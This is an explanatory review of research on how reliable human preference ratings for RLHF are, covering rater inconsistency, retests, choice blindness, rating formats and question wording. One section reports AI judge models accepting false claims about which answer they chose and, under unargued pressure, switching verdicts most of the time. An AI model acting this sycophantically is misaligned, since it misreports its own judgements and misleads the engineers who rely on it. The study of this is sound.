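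They recommend using the tests of stability, wording, layout and coherence described earlier to detect these problems. Most of the widely used preference datasets don't allow such checks because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so they looked for approximate repeats in two datasets that allowed some comparison.

### How often raters score similar items differently

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, most of whom then talked to AI models about subjects they chose. These participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw the resulting number. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good.

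The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts are requests that someone might send to an AI, not AI answers, so the ratings can show how consistently people judge harm, but they show little about how consistently people judge whether an answer is good.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

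Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70, the rater may have noticed a real difference between the two answers. An appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold. That pool may include many pairs of different answers to one prompt, which a rater would have good reason to score differently.

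A bigger problem with the PluriHarms figure is that the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that only three of those pairs are equivalent. In one of the others, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the second more harmful, but a rater who scored it 20 points higher still counts towards the 35.7%. Their detailed breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are of this sort.

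On the three equivalent pairs of prompts, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These are better estimates, although they come from only three pairs.

### The 44 repeated answers

Ghafouri and colleagues also narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer, to the same prompt, from the same model. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

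Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of inconsistent ratings only. They acknowledge that the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The classes also rest on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take the close match between content and class as evidence that their types are meaningful. But they decided the class partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so some of the match comes from their own method. Each person in PRISM was also asked to hold six conversations, so a rater might welcome a cheerful greeting in one and find it tiresome by the sixth.

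A more mundane explanation for some cases may be that PRISM participants always had other answers to compare with. The same answer might score 70 beside three bad ones and 40 beside three good ones. At the start of a conversation, participants saw up to four answers from different models. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences measured this finely depend heavily on context.

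In later turns, a model sometimes produces the same text twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which the rater scored at 100 and 50. The two copies probably appeared side by side on one screen, since it is unlikely that someone typed that exact sentence in two separate conversations and got the same reply. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM scores bunch at 50, because the slider stays there until someone moves it. So the rater may have given one copy 100 and never moved the slider for the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of exactly 50.

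This can't be the whole explanation, because the reply to "Hello" received three scores and the later turns showed only two answers at a time. But where it does apply, the inconsistency is a measurement artefact caused by the rater leaving a slider alone, not a change of mind or a sign of a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that raters were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. This is a fair reply to the idea that a few lazy raters cause the whole problem. It is less convincing for duplicate answers, since a careful person may see no point in scoring the same text twice.

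### One request in two wordings

The three pairs of equivalent prompts from PluriHarms avoid the problem of the untouched duplicate, because each rater judged two separate prompts. One pair is about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, another is about how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses, and the third is about how to interfere with a nuclear reactor's controls.

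| Subject | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores within 15 points | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| App security | 48.2 | 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

Raters were consistent on the harmless question and much less consistent on the technical ones. In the most extreme case, a rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. The first asked for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms. The second asked for a plan to increase power by changing the boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, in which the rater responded to the wording rather than to the danger.

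A lack of knowledge might explain it just as well. Increasing a reactor's power sounds like an ordinary aim for an engineer, while ignoring alarms sounds reckless to anyone. A rater could firmly oppose sabotaging reactors but not realise that the second prompt describes it. In that case the rater has a stable value and has misjudged a fact. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that others might disagree.

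Averaging many ratings does not always cancel out inconsistencies, though people often call them harmless on the grounds that it does. They seem to cancel out on the app question, where many individuals changed their scores by a lot but the two averages are only a point apart. On the reactor question, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and recruiting more raters would not close that gap. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about any error that depends on the conditions in which people rate. They agree that developers could build more complicated statistical models of error, with separate settings for each rater or item, but argue that these still could not distinguish a missing preference from one that depends on the wording.

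Ghafouri and colleagues also found signs of the opposite mistake, where a rater gives the more harmful prompt the lower score. The gap was more than 15 points in 31 of 392 observations on the non-equivalent pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. The researchers class this as a non-attitude, since no sensible set of values would produce it, but they admit that the rater may have confused the two ends of the scale.

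### Do inconsistent raters change the overall verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a second argument that inconsistencies don't cancel out. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random selection of the rater's scores

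A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Most raters averaged below 1. Raters with ratios above the median rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than raters below it, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive.

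But this ratio doesn't measure whether someone gives the same answer twice. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to run from harmless prompts to plainly dangerous ones, so two prompts about self-harm may deserve very different scores. A rater who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will have a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions will have a higher ratio and, on average, give lower harm ratings. The correlation may therefore reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts more than whether they have real preferences.

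To see whether this inconsistency would affect the labels developers use, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But their appendix gives 17 flipped prompts, or 11% of the 150. Using only the more inconsistent raters flips 11 prompts. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

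Even 11% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where small changes in the group of raters can change the majority. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, and only flips beyond that number would be due to inconsistency. Filtering this way would also make the labels stricter, so developers would need some other reason to think the stricter labels were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

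They also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent, but age, education, politics and personality explained almost nothing. Of the remaining variance in their model for PluriHarms, the theme accounted for about half and the individual rater for about a ninth. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by hiring a different type of person. Like Achen's finding, this suggests that inconsistency depends more on the question than on the rater.

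### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this consistency more directly. Its main study examined whether people prefer AI answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to that information and one without. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

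The raters chose the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called that answer much better, and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. This 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance, although it makes sense that stronger preferences would be more stable. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the comparisons come from only ten people.

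It is tempting to read 68% as meaning that people have real preferences about two-thirds of the time. But someone who guesses will match their earlier choice half the time by luck. If a rater has settled views on a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest, then, ignoring ties,

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.68

which gives s = 0.36. On this reading, the rater has a settled view on only 36% of pairs.

Alternatively, the rater might lean towards one answer in every pair. If they pick their favoured answer with probability p each time, they repeat themselves when they pick it twice or reject it twice:

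p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. This rater has a preference about every pair and acts on it 80% of the time. The same calculations for the two strengths of preference give:

| Original preference | Same answer on repeat | Settled share, if the rest are guesses | Chance of picking the favoured answer, if equal for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 59% | 17% | 71% |
| Strong | 74% | 48% | 85% |
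| All | 68% | 36% | 80% |

The two readings imply different limits on how accurate a reward model can be. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicts 72.8% of strong preferences. If raters have settled views on 48% of these pairs and guess on the rest, even a perfect model would be right only 74% of the time, so this one is almost as good as it could be. If raters instead follow a real leaning 85% of the time, a perfect model would be right 85% of the time, and this one could still improve a good deal. The same uncertainty applies to the 60 to 75% agreement that reward models reached in work published up to 2023.

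Asking a third time would not distinguish a rater who sometimes guesses from one who always leans, because both would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With four judgements, the rater who sometimes guesses would give the same answer every time on 44% of pairs and the one who always leans on 41%, and researchers would need more than a thousand pairs to detect that difference reliably. With ten judgements the difference would be obvious (36% against 11%), but by then the rater would surely remember the pair.

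In all 75 comparisons, the rater had first preferred one answer, so later rating the two about the same (a tie) seems to count as a change of preference. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the main study. If guessing raters also chose a tie 18% of the time, they would repeat their original choice by luck only 41% of the time, and the settled share would rise from 36% to 46%.

Larger retests need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, because fewer would give little information about an individual. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

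### What repetition alone cannot tell

High agreement between a rater's answers is only limited evidence that they reflect a value, since a bias can be just as stable. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive" will be consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency tests cannot detect this. A longer gap between judgements makes raters less likely to repeat a choice because they remember it. But more of them will also have changed their minds for good reasons, such as learning something new, and a developer who discards inconsistent ratings will lose theirs.

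Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The baker who answers from one of her ten thoughts about feedback gives the same answer twice 58% of the time, and so does someone who has firm views on 16% of pairs and guesses on the rest. A developer might record that the baker leans towards honesty, but would have nothing to record for the other person on most pairs.

Researchers can separate real change from momentary error by asking the same question at three well-spaced times, as the surveys that Converse used did. If raters are changing their minds, agreement should fall as the gap gets longer, whereas momentary errors should be about as common after a month as after a week. If agreement is low and stays the same, the raters could have no view, as Converse argued, or the question could fail to capture the view they have, as Achen argued. To find out which, researchers would have to change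 the question or learn how the raters reached their answers, because repeating the same question would not settle it.

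## Whether raters know what they chose and why

Asking raters why they chose an answer may not reveal how they reached their judgement. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people sincerely give reasons that seem to have little to do with their choices. In some experiments, people even explain choices they did not make. If the baker says she picked the flattering answer because it took her concept seriously, a developer might treat that as evidence of what she values, but she may have picked it for a different reason.

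### Mistaken explanations

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

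In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected response (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

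Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. People who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, which supports this explanation. On this view, explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A rater who rejects an answer because it gives a dangerous dose will probably say so, but one who favours whichever answer is on the right will probably give a different reason.

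The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Someone could know that she compared the stockings and judged one pair to be finer, without knowing what caused her to judge it so. That argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, since the developer needs to know what caused the judgement.

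There is also more recent evidence that people explain some choices well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as they would when renting a home, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with the process they inferred from the choices using computational models. Accuracy varied a lot between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Participants were also more accurate than informed observers, which is hard to explain if people only guess at their own reasons as an observer would.

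These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's if people know which qualities they weighed but don't notice influences they didn't think to consider. AI answers don't come with a list of attributes, though, so raters probably find a choice between two answers harder to describe than a choice between flats.

### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found that people can even fail to notice when they are handed the option they rejected. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three occasions, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

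Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting what they said in interviews afterwards. They explained their choices as confidently and in as much detail after a swap as after an ordinary choice. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that he liked her dark hair. Others cited a feature of the face they had really chosen. They might mention her smile, though the woman in the photograph they were now looking at was solemn. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap.

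In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed the rater one answer on a new page, under a heading stating that they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. For four choices per rater, this was the answer they had rejected. Raters didn't object to 91% of these 200 swaps.

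One rater compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose the one explaining that Venus shines in the morning sky and that people had come to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised that answer's "specific and accurate information" about brightness.

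Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they matched:

| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the original answer | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

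The rater in the Lucifer example belongs in the third row. The raters in the second row are more surprising, because they described the answer they had chosen while looking at a different one. They seem to have remembered something about their choice, whether or not they realised the page was wrong.

### Why a rater might let a swap pass

Wu's software recorded each click before it swapped the answers, so the label was whatever the rater had picked with both answers in view. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. Wu argues that raters who notice a swap and stay silent still produce a corrupted training signal, but this would be true only if a developer's software also swapped answers and stored the results, which doesn't happen in ordinary rating. The experiment tests whether raters would catch a mistake in the record. Repeat ratings are a better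 test of whether they would make the same choice again.

The 91% figure is probably too high even as a measure of how often raters fail to notice a swap. Wu used language models to code the responses and counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen. A rater who only criticised the answer was counted as having missed the swap. Eleven of the 50 raters objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

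People may notice that their choice has been swapped but have many reasons to stay silent. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never objected had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant reacted with surprise to the first two wrong pictures but still gave reasons for having chosen them.

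If people knowingly invent reasons for a swapped picture, the 21% of Wu's explanations that fit the swapped answer don't prove that those raters were fooled. Asked to justify a text, they may have looked for something good about it. But silent detection can't explain every unreported swap. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. They may have missed the others, or noticed and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember.

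Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people notice that their choice was swapped. In Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor playing the researcher either fixed it confidently or fumbled. Among participants who saw him fumble, detection rose from 11% on the swap before the error to 44% on the next one. It stayed at 13% in a group that saw no error. The effect faded by the last swap. A larger online study on Prolific changed only the welcome message, making the researchers seem more or less experienced. The effect was smaller and also faded. Raters may reasonably trust a professional-looking website's record of their choice over their own memory.

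However, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, gave participants a button for saying they had preferred the other face, and participants still accepted 77% of swaps. The researchers also cite several studies that found no link between choice blindness and the desire to make a good impression. Their own experiment suggests that people judge whether an outcome is their own choice partly by what their hand did. When the software dragged the cursor towards the wrong face, participants accepted the result only 27% of the time. When it dragged the cursor to the wrong place but showed the face they wanted there, they rejected that face 59% of the time. Wu's raters had clicked normally, and the next page no longer showed where each answer had been.

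Forgetting and indifference may account for much of the rest. Each rater read 40 answers, and the two answers about Lucifer both mention a bright object in the sky, so a rater could easily confuse them. Wu's raters also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Many pairs may have been close to a tie, and someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to object when shown the other. Wu did not ask raters how strong their preferences were, so we can't tell whether they forgot their choice or never had a firm preference.

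Whichever explanation is right, a developer should be cautious about written reasons. The reasons raters gave after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer can't use length or writing time to tell them apart. Over a third of the reasons were too vague to show which answer the rater meant. A written reason can still be useful, for example by pointing to a factual error the developer can check, but it is weak evidence of why the rater chose the answer. The same doubt applies to criteria that raters write for themselves.

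### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't fully avoid these problems, because some models also accept false statements about what they chose. In Wu's second experiment, fifteen language models compared 200 pairs of answers and explained each choice. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after Wu's false reply.

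The models gave in much more often under pressure. In this version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said, without giving an argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This is sycophancy rather than choice blindness, since the models were told correctly what they had chosen and switched anyway.

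Each model's first reply stayed in the conversation, so unlike Wu's human raters, it could reread its choice. To test how much the written explanation helped, Wu had the models give only their choice at first. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still rejected it almost every time. Wu infers that some models had only been matching the false statement against their own earlier text.

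These results have little bearing on AI judges that give a single verdict and get no reply. They matter more when someone can argue with the judge, such as an engineer who expected a different winner. Many of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind those available in late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### Training on reversed labels

Wu's third experiment tested the effect of labels that really are wrong. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, after reversing a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The test comparisons kept their original labels. Wu measured accuracy on these and the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one on average.

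The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when about 33% were wrong for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice the wrong labels.

Much of the fall in the margin is simple arithmetic. If a share s of the labels is wrong at random, then

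recorded share choosing A = 0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (true share choosing A − 0.5)

Suppose people really choose A over B 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Labels reversed | Recorded share choosing A | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap halves when about 24% of the labels are wrong, a rate between Wu's two figures. But A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, so a model that learned these shares perfectly would still rank the answers in the same order. Stable accuracy is therefore partly good news, because it means that random errors cancel out.

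The effects of the label errors did not cancel out completely. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's verdicts differed from those of the version trained on clean labels on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels would probably have changed some verdicts too, but two models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ on many answers.

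Wu then used corrupted versions of the smaller model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the uncorrupted reward model graded the picks. The uncorrupted model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than random ones. The advantage over random picks shrank as corruption increased and reached zero at 50%, which was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. An ordinary accuracy check would also have caught this failure, since accuracy had fallen 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. Because the grader was itself a reward model, the experiment shows how far the corrupted models departed from the uncorrupted one, but it doesn't show whether people would have liked the answers less.

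The corrupted models gave their own picks increasingly high scores as the number of answers grew, even at 50% corruption. Wu describes this as an illusion of improvement. It would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A rising reward score is therefore no evidence that answers are getting better. The scores from the model trained on 50% reversed labels tended to rise with the length of the answer, so they weren't purely random.

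Wu acknowledges that random reversals are a poor model of constructed preferences, which can push many raters in the same direction. Wu therefore also reversed the 30% of labels where the reward model gave the two answers the closest scores. This nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest score differences left it mostly intact. But raters who can't decide between two answers would pick each about half the time. Wu reversed *every* label on the close pairs, which does more damage than indecision because it trains the model on the opposite of what raters chose.

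Accuracy checks are weakest against errors that the training and test labels share. If both sets of labels are biased towards longer answers, for example, a reward model that learns the bias will score better on the test. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only months after the dataset's release, by inspecting the data by hand. Wu's statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers usually don't have. To find a bias that all their labels share, developers would have to collect some judgements under different conditions and check whether they change.

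## How the form of the question changes the answer

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported preference reversals, in which people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Something similar could happen with ratings of AI answers. The baker may not notice that the flattering answer never mentions the rent if she scores it on its own, but she would almost certainly notice if she saw the blunt answer beside it.

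### Scores and choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared separate ratings with side-by-side choices, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen paid raters scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw both answers and either picked one or called them equal. The scores were then converted into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4, and compared with the direct choices. The researchers write that the two formats disagreed for 58% of human comparisons and 59.4% of those made by the AI judge GPT-3.5-Turbo, but their tables swap the two figures.

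The human results break down as follows:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties. About 80% of answers received one of the three scores above 4, which made ties likely, and someone who gives two answers a 6 may still prefer one. Reversals are rarer, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

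Different people used each format, so the format may not have caused all of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one rater's choice matched the majority of three others using the same format. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between the two formats. So changing both the people and the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The comparison is imperfect because each format's verdict pooled three raters, and two panels should agree more often than one person and a panel. The format probably had some effect, but much less than 58% suggests. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results isolate the effect of format better because the same model used both formats. It picked opposite winners in 8.9% of 42,000 pairs.

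Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same people score two answers on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the choices at 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so a choice can reveal differences too small to change a score. The study probably understates the effect of format, because raters had just written down their scores and may have wanted to be consistent, and the researchers had removed outlying judgements.

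Asking people to choose between items also avoids differences in how they use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others did so up to 81% of the time. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items instead, as did eight people judging image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026). Comparisons were more reliable in both studies, but they don't show whether either item was good.

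The format also affected how trained models compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made choices, the choice-trained model's picks won 11.2 percentage points more often than ordinary Alpaca answers, and the score-trained model's picks won 5.3 points more often. When the judges gave scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model. With only 553 requests, that 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that the choice-trained model lost its clear lead than that the score-trained model overtook it.

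Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between training on scores and training on choices. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two answers higher, their best model trained on scores got 93.0%, and their best model trained on choices, starting from the same base, got 92.7%. A model trained on both got 94.1%.

### Whether raters can call a tie

Wang and colleagues did not let raters call two answers equally good, because they wanted raters to commit to a choice and look harder for differences. This may work when there is a small difference to find, but otherwise something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, may decide the choice. In their data, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. They later discarded the 22% of pairs for which the average preference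 rounded to zero. This removes many near-ties, but two raters with mild, opposite preferences produce the same zero as two raters with no preference.

Offering a tie creates a different problem, since people disagree about when to use it. Among the aesthetic experts, one never called a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time. On SEAL Showdown, a public leaderboard, users can choose "both good" or "both bad", which is more informative than a plain tie. But according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the ranking counts every tie as half a win for each model, so two good answers affect it in the same way as two bad ones.

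### Wording and training

Small changes of wording can shift a rating even when the meaning stays the same, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for about 13% of people in a survey of 15. Every RLHF algorithm assumes that people choose in a particular way, and researchers usually try to make that assumption match how people actually choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to use such effects to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes.

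They taught participants the rules of a game in which a car crosses a grid, then showed them pairs of short clips and asked which path they preferred. Suppose the car starts ten moves from a destination worth 50 points, loses a point per move and gains a point per coin:

| Clip | Score so far | Moves still needed | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives two squares away, collecting two coins | 0 | 12 | 38 |
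| B: drives two squares towards the destination | −2 | 8 | 40 |

An algorithm that assumes people add up the points in the clip predicts that they will prefer A, while one that assumes they judge the quality of the decisions predicts B. If people choose by a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes, it will learn the wrong values from sensible choices.

Showing one of these quantities beside each clip moved people's choices towards the corresponding rule, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate a quantity and choose by it also worked, with ten people in each group. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the score so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?"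 made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random events, a question the researchers had written to favour one rule significantly favoured another.

How developers interpret the results partly determines whether these methods measure preferences better or create them. Someone who prefers B can truthfully say that A has better immediate outcomes. Her answer is useful to an algorithm that treats it as a judgement about immediate outcomes, and is misleading only if the developer records it as a preference for A.

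Training people to follow a rule is more worrying. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants afterwards how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". Those taught to prefer the better possible final score averaged 6.3, so the training may have helped them apply a standard they already held, though they might also have agreed with it because they had just been taught it. Those taught to prefer the higher score so far averaged only 4.2, but their choices still moved towards that rule. These people were partly reporting the rule instead of their own preference. Their data was also no more useful for following the rule more closely, since the algorithm learned to drive well less often from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning from that kind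 of choice.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives an older example of instructions producing agreement. Researchers at UCLA wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television, and their coders largely agreed with each other. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of home-video mishaps, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would agree with that. Detailed rules are useful when a company wants raters to apply its policy, but when it wants the raters' own opinions, the rules may replace them.

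### What raters believe about the model

Two people with the same values can make different choices because they expect the model to behave differently. Suppose one clip shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the short road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the long one, even though both want to arrive quickly and safely.

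Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each containing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers analysed data from 46 people in each group.

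People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A person picked at random from the crash group would be more cautious than one picked at random from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no introductory video. The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain judgements.

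Participants' written comments support the researchers' explanation that the crash video changed what people thought of the car, because those who had seen it described the car's abilities less favourably. But the video may also have made accidents more vivid, and someone who has just watched a crash might choose caution for any car.

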